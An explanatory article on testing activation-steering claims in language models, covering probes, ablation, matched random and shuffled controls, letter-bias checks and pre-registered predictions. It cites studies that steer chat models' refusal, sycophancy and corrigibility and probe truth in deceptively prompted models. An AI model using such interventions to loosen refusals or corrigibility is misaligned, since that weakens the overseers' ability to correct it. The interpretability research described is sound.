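# Testing claims about activation steering in language models: predictions stated in advance, and checks on new data and other models

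## Probes, steering vectors and the claims built on them

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal state while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, to change how readily they refuse requests, and to shift the tone or topic of their answers. They also use it as evidence about how models work. A researcher finds a pattern inside the model that correlates with some property, such as whether a statement is true, then strengthens or weakens that pattern and sees whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the researcher may conclude that the model was already relying on the pattern. Researchers disagree about when that conclusion follows, and the most useful way to settle a particular case is to test what the conclusion predicts about data and models that nobody has looked at yet.

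### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a model that is small by today's standards and was common in early steering work, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the current vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers at a given layer and token are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine the probability of each possible next token.

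Since layers add to the stream, an experimenter can add to it too. Later layers process the sum as they would if an earlier layer had produced it.

When a model chooses between two answers, the finest-grained measure of its behaviour is the margin, which is the logit of the answer it gives minus the logit of the alternative. Suppose "True" has a logit of 4.0 and "False" has a logit of 2.5, so the margin is 1.5. An intervention that changes these logits to 3.0 and 2.6 cuts the margin to 0.4 without changing the answer, so a count of changed answers would miss the effect. Researchers often fix the order of subtraction, always taking "True" minus "False", so that a change of sign means the answer has changed.

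### Reading and pushing along a direction

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes the score w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and h. If the score is positive, the probe classifies the property as present. For example, if w = (2, 1), b = −8 and h = (2, 1), the score is 4 + 1 − 8 = −3, so the probe classifies the property as absent.

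Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two true statements score 5 and −1 and two false ones score 2 and −3, the probe ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used a probe to predict from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be correct. On a synthetic logic task, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's own token probabilities.

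A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations during a run to change its behaviour. The most common method for computing one is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation over examples without a given property from the average over examples with it.

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

If the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). Steering is then

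h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. With α = 5, the activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), and the probe's score rises from −3 to 7.

Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction, to see whether the behaviour needs it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the ablated activation is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The probe now scores it at −7, lower than the average negative example's −5. So ablation is not always neutral. In this case a zero component along v is well on the "absent" side, so removing the component also pushes the activation toward "absent".

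A probe's weights can also serve as the steering vector, but the same α then has a quite different effect. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared probe vectors with difference-of-means vectors across 150 concepts. On two of its three models, the probe vectors needed an α roughly 20 times larger for a comparable effect. On the third model, the usable range of α for probe vectors was over 20 times smaller than on the other two. The value of α alone therefore gives little information about the strength of an intervention. The dose is more informative because it expresses that strength in a unit that can be compared across layers and models, such as the standard deviation of ordinary activations along the direction.

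### Why a readable property may be an unused one

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers, which take readings throughout a network without influencing it. A probe can show that information is available at a layer, but not whether any later layer uses it. Several papers in 2019 and 2020 showed how much the information available at a layer can differ from the information the network uses.

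One worry was that a probe might learn the task itself rather than detect what the model had already represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in a vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict these tags from ELMo, an early language model. A probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real tags and 92.8 percent on the random ones. A linear probe scored almost the same on the real tags (97.2 percent) but only 71.2 percent on the random ones. This is a good reason to keep probes linear, although 71.2 percent is still a high score on random tags.

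Even a simple probe can pick up incidental information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified tense with about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, because accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 percent for other models that started with random word vectors.

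The most direct way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds was to remove that information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on the language model BERT, deleted the direction it found, and repeated the process until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. Probes could identify the start of a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for guessing the most common label, yet deleting that information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94 percent. Deleting coarse part of speech, which probes could also identify easily, lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen directions lowered it by between 4 and 5. This was an early random-direction control, meaning the same intervention at matched size along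 a direction with no intended meaning. The researchers edited a late stage of the model, and they acknowledge that it may have used phrase boundaries earlier.

The gap between probe accuracy and intervention effect persists in newer models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports near-perfect probes at every layer of two models that handle both images and text. Intervening along a single direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B and no detectable one in BAGEL. The way researchers fit probes may partly explain the gap, since training optimises how well a probe decodes information and does not account for the effect of intervening along its direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that probes without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) tend to find directions that decode well but work badly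 as interventions. Choosing the penalty based on intervention results mostly fixed this.

### How steering began

If reading a model's activations is not enough, intervening on them looks like the remedy, and this became easier between 2022 and 2024. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make a small GPT-2 produce one chosen sentence, without changing the model's weights. Vectors added in the middle layers recovered the target sentences almost perfectly, whether they came from novels, news, film dialogue or Wikipedia. This is an impressive degree of control, but if some vector exists for nearly any sentence, a vector's effect on the output cannot by itself show that the model normally uses that vector.

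Later methods computed the vector from the model's own activations instead of searching for it. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to tell true answers from false ones. They shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes towards "true", measuring the shift in standard deviations. The share of truthful answers from the model Alpaca rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers explicitly made no claim to understand mechanistically what the shift did inside the model.

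Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built steering vectors from only a pair of prompts. Their method, activation addition, subtracts the activations for one prompt, for example "Hate", from those for another, such as "Love", and adds the scaled difference to the activations in a new run. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2 percent to over 90 percent.

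A steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the final answer letter. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had a much smaller effect. Adding it lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

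### Three claims of rising strength

Results like these can support a control claim, a mechanism claim or a representation claim, and it is not always clear which one a paper is making.

The control claim is that steering along the direction changes the behaviour. It fails if the margin does not change as steering strength increases across the range in which the model still writes coherently. It also fails, as a claim about this direction in particular, if random vectors of the same length change the margin just as much.

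The mechanism claim is that the model uses the direction to produce the behaviour without steering. This does not follow from the control claim, because an intervention can change the output through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024. Ablation is the natural test. If the component along v normally varies from case to case, and removing it shifts the margin no more than a random-direction control does, the model was not depending on v in those cases.

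If ablating a probe's direction doesn't change a model's performance, the model may still depend on the property the probe reads. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a two-coordinate example in which an activation contains the same value twice, h = (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves (0, y). Performance collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second, but in both cases a newly trained probe can still read y. Jiang found the same in real networks, where a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy after single-direction ablation in every case tested. When Jiang deleted directions until linear probes failed, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their relative accuracy, compared with under 3 percent for random deletions of equal size. A null result from ablating one direction is therefore evidence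 against reliance on that direction, but it is evidence against reliance on the property only if a refitted probe also fails.

The representation claim is that the direction represents the concept in its label, not a feature that usually occurs with it. Panickssery and colleagues' prompts show how easily a correlated feature can affect the direction. They took activations at the answer letter, which always separate by whether the letter is A or B, so any separation by behaviour has to appear in addition to that one. Cases where one is present without the other, the concept or the correlated feature, would refute the claim if the direction tracked the correlated feature.

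In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and broke down a truth probe for the model into features, using a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of many learned directions. Only about 12 percent of the features the probe weighted most heavily were also among those to which the model's True–False margin was most sensitive. Ablating these shared features flipped up to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for features important only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones. This is decent evidence for the mechanism claim that the model uses the shared features. But in a check on 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy did not improve. The researchers take this to mean that ablation removed evidence of truth. Ablating a direction that simply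 favours the word "True" would produce much the same pattern, so the representation claim remains unsettled.

### Predictions that can fail

A falsifiable prediction specifies the model, direction, layer, steering strength, test cases and measure before the outcome is known, along with a result that would count against the claim. For example, "At layer 13, two standard deviations along v will raise the mean margin on these 200 questions by more than 95 of 100 random directions do" is falsifiable, while "Steering along v will affect honesty" is too vague. A falsifiable prediction becomes a registered prediction once someone records it with its pass criterion before examining the data.

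Held-out cases, in the strict sense, are examples that nobody used to choose the direction, the layer or the dose. Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on 50 questions they had not used to build them, but they also compared layers on those same questions. A held-out distribution goes further, because its examples come from a source that differs in a stated way, such as template, task or setting, from the one the researcher used to find the direction.

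Two other conditions affect what a failed prediction means. One is baseline saturation, where the unsteered model shows the behaviour so rarely or so often that even steering with a real effect hardly changes the rate. The other is the decision locus, which is the layer, token position and stage of generation at which the model's choice becomes fixed. Neither term is settled, and papers also use the terms "floor effects", "headroom" and "commitment points".

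Researchers hold three broad views of what a steering effect proves. The most confident view is that an effect along a probe's direction confirms that the probe found something the model relies on. Sceptics say the effect shows only that steering can change behaviour, which would also be true of many directions the model never uses. Others hold that steering works under conditions researchers can measure in advance, so a success or failure is informative only once they have measured those conditions.

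## The case that a steering effect confirms what a probe found

Researchers choose a probe's direction for how well it separates examples, not for its effect on the output. According to the most confident view, if adding that direction to the model's activations changes what the model does on new examples, the simplest explanation is that later layers were already using it.

Some geometry strengthens the argument. For a small push along a unit vector v, the change in the margin is roughly

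Δmargin ≈ α(v·g) = α|g| cos θ

where g lists how much the margin changes per unit of change in each entry of the activation, |g| is the length of g, and θ is the angle between v and g. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A direction with no connection to the behaviour should therefore have less than 2 percent of the largest possible effect. A probe direction that does far better probably didn't get there by luck.

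A single steering effect could still have other explanations. The direction might fit quirks of the examples used to find it, or any push of that size might disturb the model enough to change its answers. Supporters therefore cite several results together: the direction works on examples not used to find it, reversing it reverses the effect, a stronger push has a larger effect, and pushes of similar size along other directions do much less. Either alternative could explain some of these results, but not easily all of them.

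### What three controls rule out

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for this pattern in four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility. The steering vectors were differences of means, not probe weights, but the same reasoning applies. For sycophancy, Raj computed the vector from 900 examples, used another 300 to choose the layer and help choose the dose, and kept 300 for a final test. The dose also had to keep estimated losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then fixed every choice, which gave 109 operating points, each a distinct combination of model, behaviour, layer and dose.

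Raj measured how much steering raised the average probability of the intended answer, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.72 is a gain of 0.12. Across the 109 operating points, the mean gain was 0.125 on the examples used for selection and 0.124 on the held-out cases, with a 95 percent interval of 0.105 to 0.144. So the effect doesn't come from overfitting to particular examples. At each operating point, Raj also tested 20 directions from each of three kinds of control.

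The norm-matched control adds a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and with the same coefficient. It rules out the possibility that any vector of that length would change the behaviour. But vectors of equal length may not disturb the model equally, because it may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

The second control matches the disturbance itself. Raj took 48 prompts about the six other behaviours and measured how far each intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

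KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of token x without steering and q(x) is its probability with steering. If two tokens each start at 0.5, a shift to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a KL divergence of 0.020, and a shift to 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.087. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the divergence, so a random direction that causes a quarter of the steering vector's divergence needs about twice the dose to match it. Raj adjusted the dose of each random direction until its divergence was within 10 percent of the steering vector's, which worked for 94.7 percent of them. This control rules out the explanation that the steering vector just disrupts the model's output more than a random one does.

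The label-shuffled control repeats the whole computation after swapping the positive and negative labels within each pair with probability one half. It keeps the same examples, prompt format and token position, so it rules out the possibility that these alone produce the effect. Shuffling often leaves part of the original direction in place, which makes the test harder to pass than it looks. Suppose the differences within four pairs are (3, 4), (3, −4), (3, 4) and (3, −4), which average to (3, 0). Swapping the labels of the last pair changes the average to (1.5, 2). Rescaled to the original length, this is (1.8, 2.4), which still moves 60 percent as far in the original direction.

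Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured this overlap for an anti-sycophancy vector in the model Qwen3-14B. About a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector, while the cosines of random directions had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Using more pairs does not automatically reduce the overlap, because the leftover component and the length of the shuffled average shrink at the same rate. The steering vector raised the margin by 4.23 on average, more than any of 320 random directions. Four of 320 shuffled directions raised it further, all with cosines above 0.80, so the steering vector failed this comparison at the strict threshold Luo and colleagues had set in advance. Beating a shuffled control is good evidence that the labels matter, but losing to one may only mean that the control still contained much of the steering vector.

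In Raj's study, the mean gain for each kind of control was at most about 0.004, but a mean near zero is partly a result of how the controls are drawn. A random direction and its exact opposite are equally likely, and for small pushes their effects cancel, so the mean could be close to zero even if every control had a large effect. A better measure is how often the steering vector beats nearly all the individual controls. It exceeded their 97.5th percentile at about 96 percent of operating points for norm-matched directions, 84 percent for KL-matched ones and 72.5 percent for shuffled ones. If the steering vector were another draw from the same pool, it would exceed that percentile roughly 5 to 10 percent of the time.

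These results make a strong case that the learned direction matters, though Raj chose each layer and dose to suit the steering vector and tested the controls at the same layer. Raj also warns that specificity does not make the direction "a unique mechanistic representation of the behavior". Other directions might have the same effect, and the model might rely on those instead.

A further control from Luo and colleagues weakens the geometric argument. They built random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. None raised the margin by more than the steering vector's 4.23, but one in twenty raised it by at least 3.84. Activations have thousands of entries, but much of their variation may lie along a few directions, and the output may be especially sensitive to those. A probe can therefore find an influential direction much more easily than 0.016 suggests.

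### Why the comparison is with the control and not with zero

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a model with a direction taken from a probe. They asked models to write long stories and had another language model divide the stories into events and label them. They then trained probes on activations at the end of each event to predict the type of the next one. One type was the social event, which changes a relationship between characters or their social structure. They turned the social-event probe for OLMo-3.1-32B into a steering vector and applied it from the end of the prompt onward.

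Jung and colleagues generated stories from 100 random seeds at each of six doses. For each seed, they generated one story without steering, one with the vector added, one with it subtracted, and one with a single fixed random direction of the same length. The table gives the change in the share of social events, in percentage points, compared with no steering. For the four smallest doses, the random-direction figures were calculated by subtraction from the differences they report.

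| Dose (standard deviations) | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −3.1 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

At the two largest doses, the vector clearly raised and lowered the share as intended. But the random direction also lowered it, by 7.8 points at the largest dose (95 percent interval 2.7 to 12.9), and its effect grew steadily from the second dose onward. If its effect were compared only with zero, the random direction would look like a modest but reliable way to make stories less social.

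Comparing the vector with the random direction corrects for this. At the largest dose, subtracting the vector lowered the share by 24.9 points relative to the random direction, instead of 32.7. Adding the vector raised it by 33.9 points instead of 26.1, because it had to offset whatever made the random direction lower the share. The gap between adding and subtracting is 58.8 points with either baseline, since any effect common to both cancels out.

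A pilot with Gemma-4-31B, using 30 stories per condition, shows that comparing a steering effect with zero can mislead. Gemma's probe for the next social event was about as good as OLMo's. At eight standard deviations, subtracting the vector lowered the share of social events by 13.9 points, but adding it also lowered the share, by 11.7 points. Most of the steered stories had degenerated, so someone who had only subtracted the vector could have mistaken this damage for control. At higher doses, none of the stories contained any events, which the researchers scored as a share of zero.

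The OLMo result is fairly good evidence that the probe's direction affects which events follow, though a single random direction is little evidence of how much the effects of such directions vary. Jung and colleagues chose OLMo because steering had worked in its pilot, and all 30 pilot seeds reappear among the 100. They acknowledge that steering throughout a story does not establish what role the direction plays when the model is not steered.

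### Causal features on unfamiliar inputs

If a model uses a feature to solve a task, that feature should still be informative when irrelevant details of the task change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this by predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to develop the predictor. They covered five tasks and ten changes to the inputs, including typos, translated names and rephrased instructions.

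One task gives the model a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob were working at the shop. Bob decided to give a book to" and asks for the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that models solve this by computing an intermediate variable, the position of the unrepeated name (here "first", for Alice). The researchers located this variable by searching for a small set of directions that, when copied from one prompt's run into another's, changed the answer in the way the variable implies.

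Their first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the variable properly on a new input. Suppose the new input is the sentence about Alice and Bob. The researchers copy its position variable into the model's run on another sentence, which the model normally answers correctly. If that sentence mentions Carol and then Dan, and Carol's name is repeated, the normal answer is Dan. With "first" copied in, the answer should become Carol. The researchers repeat this with k different sentences and use the success rate as the score:

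score = (number of runs with the expected answer) / k

If nine out of ten runs give the expected answer, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new input is probably correct. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the position in its usual way, so its answer is less trustworthy. Other versions of the method use the probability of the expected answer instead of a count.

The second method, value probing, avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a linear classifier, only on examples that the model answers correctly, to read the variable's value from the directions they located. The score is the probability the classifier gives to its most likely value. A probability of 0.98 for "first" suggests a correct answer, while 0.55 suggests that the model's internal state lies between the two values and that its answer may be wrong.

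Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. When the researchers replaced common American names with Chinese ones, a correctness probe at the location of the causal variable had an AUROC of 0.806. The same kind of probe scored 0.607 at the last token of the prompt and 0.541 on the background variables, the activations outside the causal variable. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 on this task.

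This supports the idea that features a model uses generalise better than those it does not use, but it supports steering claims only indirectly. Huang and colleagues copied in values that the model had produced itself on other prompts, whereas a steering vector can push activations far beyond their normal range. A causal effect also does not guarantee that a feature will predict correctness on unfamiliar inputs. The same study found features in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly on such inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly.

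### What the view predicts

Someone who takes a steering effect as confirmation of a probe has to accept four predictions, any of which could fail.

The first is sign reversal. If adding a direction makes a behaviour more likely, subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely, each compared with a matched control. When Luo and colleagues reversed their vector, its effect on the margin changed from 4.23 to −3.90, almost exactly as predicted. The prediction did less well when Raj moved from multiple-choice questions to free text, where another language model rated responses from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores changed as predicted, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with the vector subtracted and 2.77 with it added. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector, so a claim that this vector controls hallucination in general would fail this test.

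Larger doses should also have larger effects, until the text starts to break down. Since the random direction in OLMo produced a rough dose response too, the steering vector's response has to be steeper than the control's. The mechanism claim also requires an effect at doses that occur in ordinary use. OLMo's results are weak on this point. At one and two standard deviations, neither adding nor subtracting the vector had a reliable effect, and both had one only at 16 and 32. The model may use the direction, but with effects too small to detect in 100 stories, or it may respond only to pushes that never occur naturally.

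The third prediction is that the effect is specific. Matched controls should do much less than the steering vector, and the vector should mostly leave unrelated behaviour alone. Raj's vectors easily meet the first condition but do less well on the second. Under the limit of 3 percentage points on the protected benchmarks, accuracy on a separate set of school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. In OLMo, adding the social vector at the largest dose also cut the share of events that change the physical world by 24.5 points. This drop was not an automatic result of the rise in social events, because one event can have several labels. Supporters can reply that behaviours share features. If so, the overlap between two steering vectors should predict how much each affects the other's behaviour. Raj tested this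 and found only a weak relationship, with a rank correlation of 0.29.

The last prediction is that the direction should transfer to a held-out distribution if the model uses the same feature there. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 conditions and was statistically clear in 9, but in one it clearly had the opposite sign. Hallucination vectors did better on TruthfulQA, with clear effects in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions. Where a sycophancy vector had clearly worked on its own topic, it kept a median of 46.5 percent of its gain on the other topic. That figure could come either from a feature that the model uses for both topics or from a vector that is partly about sycophancy and partly about the topic, so a supporter needs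 to say beforehand how much of the gain should carry over.

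## The case that a steering effect shows only that behaviour can be moved

A steering vector can meet all four of these predictions even if the model hardly uses its direction. Suppose the margin between "True" and "False" depends on two entries of the activation:

m = x + 0.1y

True statements average 2 on x and 0.1 on y, while false ones average −2 and −0.1. If x also varies a lot for unrelated reasons while y barely varies, y separates the two groups more cleanly, and a probe may put most of its weight on y. But y contributes only 0.01 to a typical margin of about 2.

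Adding −30 along y lowers the margin for a typical true statement from 2.01 to −0.99, so the answer flips to "False". Adding +30 flips the answer for false statements to "True", and adding more has a larger effect. The vector also beats a random-direction control, since in an activation with 4,096 entries a random vector of the same length would typically change the margin by about 0.5, compared with 3 for this one. The effect will also transfer to a new distribution if later layers respond to y in the same way there. But removing y completely would change the margin by only 0.01.

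Sceptics assume by default that a steering effect shows only that behaviour can be moved. A large enough push along almost any direction that affects the output will move an activation across a decision boundary, whether or not the model normally uses that direction to cross it.

A second argument is that behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector. For small pushes, the logits change by roughly αJv, where the matrix J gives the change in each logit per unit change in each activation entry. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if the logits depend only on the first two entries of a three-entry activation, steering with (1, 2, 0) and with (1, 2, 50) gives identical outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that, where such a v₀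 exists, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to any given one.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality, and found little change in those traits in the generated text. But the result would be the same if random directions do little anyway. They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors from another method. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the two had a cosine of −0.54 but gave similar sentiment scores. This could mean that very different vectors work equally well, but two vectors that both did nothing would also give similar scores.

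### Whether the effect follows the meaning or the letter

A steering vector can produce the desired answers to multiple-choice questions without carrying the intended meaning. If the desired answer was always C when a researcher computed the vector, the vector may just favour the letter C. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) test for this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with a method they call Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. They keep the vector, layer, token position and dose fixed, then reassign the answer letters on the same held-out items.

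Their main dataset, NormBank, classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The researchers computed difference-of-means vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. With these letters, a vector that points from taboo to expected might lower the score for taboo by 1, leave normal unchanged and raise expected by 2. The table shows what should happen after the letters change.

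| Letter | Original meaning | New meaning | Score change if the effect follows the meaning | Score change if it follows the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | taboo | expected | +2 | −1 |
| B | normal | taboo | −1 | 0 |
| C | expected | normal | 0 | +2 |

If the three scores started out equal, a vector that follows the meaning would make the model answer A, while one that follows the letter would make it answer C. With the original letters, both vectors would make it answer C, so that test can't tell them apart.

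Gao and colleagues measured each possibility as a difference between two score changes:

meaning effect = change for the letter that now means "expected" − change for the letter that now means "taboo"

letter effect = change for C − change for A

In the table, a vector that follows the letter has a letter effect of 2 − (−1) = 3 and a meaning effect of −1 − 0 = −1. The researchers calculated these effects for all three pairs of labels in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, subtracted the effects of random vectors of the same length, and averaged the results.

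With the original letters, steering raised the margin by 4.63, which would normally count as a clear success. Under the reassignment in the table, the letter effect was 3.00 and the meaning effect was −0.33. Across all five reassignments, the letter effect ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 and the meaning effect from −0.97 to 2.18. The 2.18 came from the reassignment that kept A as taboo, so a fall in A's score counted towards both effects.

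Averaging over all six assignments of letters to meanings, including the original, roughly separates the effect of the letters from the effect of the meanings. Each letter stands for each meaning equally often, so any fixed preference for a letter cancels out of the meaning effect. On the reported figures, the average letter effect is about 3.6 and the average meaning effect is about 1.0. The vectors did carry some meaning, but more than three quarters of the original gain seems to have come from the letters.

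C had also always been in the third row, so Gao and colleagues varied the order of the rows and tried X, Y, Z and 1, 2, 3 as labels. In all four models, the effect depended more on the label's place in alphabetical or numerical order than on its row. The effect was also much weaker with the new labels. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with 1, 2 and 3.

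The result depends on the model and probably on the layer. In the tests with varied rows and labels, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect in Qwen2.5-7B (2.20 against 1.55) but smaller in Llama-3.1-8B (0.08 against 0.56). Averaged over the four models, the meaning effect was larger halfway through the layers, and the letter effect was larger three quarters of the way through, the depth used in the main test. On a dataset of moral judgements, the meaning effect was larger under all five reassignments, but the researchers had steered three of the four models at earlier layers, so either the layer or the task could explain the difference.

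Gao and colleagues found the directions that most affected the relative logits of A, B and C. Near the end of the prompt, the part of the steering vector along those directions had 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 percent of the letter effect, while the rest kept 1.0 percent. This suggests averaging the vectors from all six assignments as a remedy. Averaging made the meaning effect larger than the letter effect in Llama and Gemma, while in Mistral the letter effect was slightly larger. The averaged vector's gain under the original letters was much smaller, at about 1.3 instead of 4.6.

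Removing the answer options can also reverse the conclusion about whether a vector works. Gao and colleagues tested Panickssery and colleagues' vectors on two Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector raised the multiple-choice margin by 3.8 in the larger model and 2.8 in the smaller one, but it did not reliably increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average multiple-choice margin but raised sycophancy in free text by 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The doses differed between the two formats, so the comparison is only qualitative.

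### Other ways to mistake a bias for a concept

A vector that corrects a model's mistakes might have repaired its reasoning, or might just make it favour the answer that happened to be right. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proposes testing the vector on rules that the model already applies with at least 95 percent accuracy. The vector counts as a repair if accuracy stays high, and as a label bias if accuracy drops mostly because the model now gives the favoured answer where that answer is wrong. The paper reports that localised steering often produces such a bias.

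This test is good at exposing false repairs, but a failure does not prove that the vector affects only the label. Even a direction that represented "this statement follows from the rule" would, if added to every case, make the model accept statements that do not follow. The test therefore needs something like Gao and colleagues' reassignment of labels to show whether the vector sets a real variable to the wrong value or only makes the model prefer a word.

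*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* searched three models for a set of directions representing whether a piece of arithmetic is correct. Intervening on the directions it found could turn wrong predictions into right ones, but the directions did not represent correctness. On held-out cases, a probe recovered the true answer from them no better than chance, while another probe recovered the model's own prediction perfectly. The intervention had corrected wrong predictions by reversing the model's verdict, which would also make a right prediction wrong.

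### A state that the model computes from

To show that a model uses an edited value, a researcher needs to know what should happen next if it does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses a task where this is known. The model reads a sequence of moves and writes down the state after each one. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. From any given visible part, a move either keeps the hidden bit or flips it.

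Suppose the model has just written a hidden bit of 1. The researchers change the model's internal representation of the bit to 0 but leave the written 1 in place. A model that computes from the edited value will then write 0 if the next move keeps the bit and 1 if the next move flips it. An edit that only made the model more likely to write 0 would give 0 in both cases.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out these intermediate states under two sets of rules, based on the groups Q₈ and D₈. They then edited activations at layer 12 along at most 16 directions. The next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80 percent of cases for Q₈ and 91 percent for D₈, compared with about 2 percent for edits along random directions. Changing the next move while keeping the edited state also changed the answer as expected.

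The researchers also checked that the edit didn't directly supply the next answer. They copied an activation from a run in which the next hidden bit differed from the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80 percent of cases for Q₈ and 90 percent for D₈. So the edit supplied a value, which the researchers call a register, and the model computed the answer from it.

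Probes could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token even in versions of the model that had not learned to write intermediate states. But in those versions the next state matched the edited value only at chance level, so the model was not using the bit that the probes read. The main results also held in Mistral-7B. The experiment shows that an edit can change a state the model uses, but because Shih and colleagues had trained the model to write its state at exactly the edited token, it does not show how often ordinary steering vectors do so.

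They set out what evidence each of three interpretations of an edit requires:

- **A direct effect on the output.** Apply the edit at the final output stage and check whether the answer changes.
- **Control of later computation.** Apply the edit before later layers and check whether behaviour changes.
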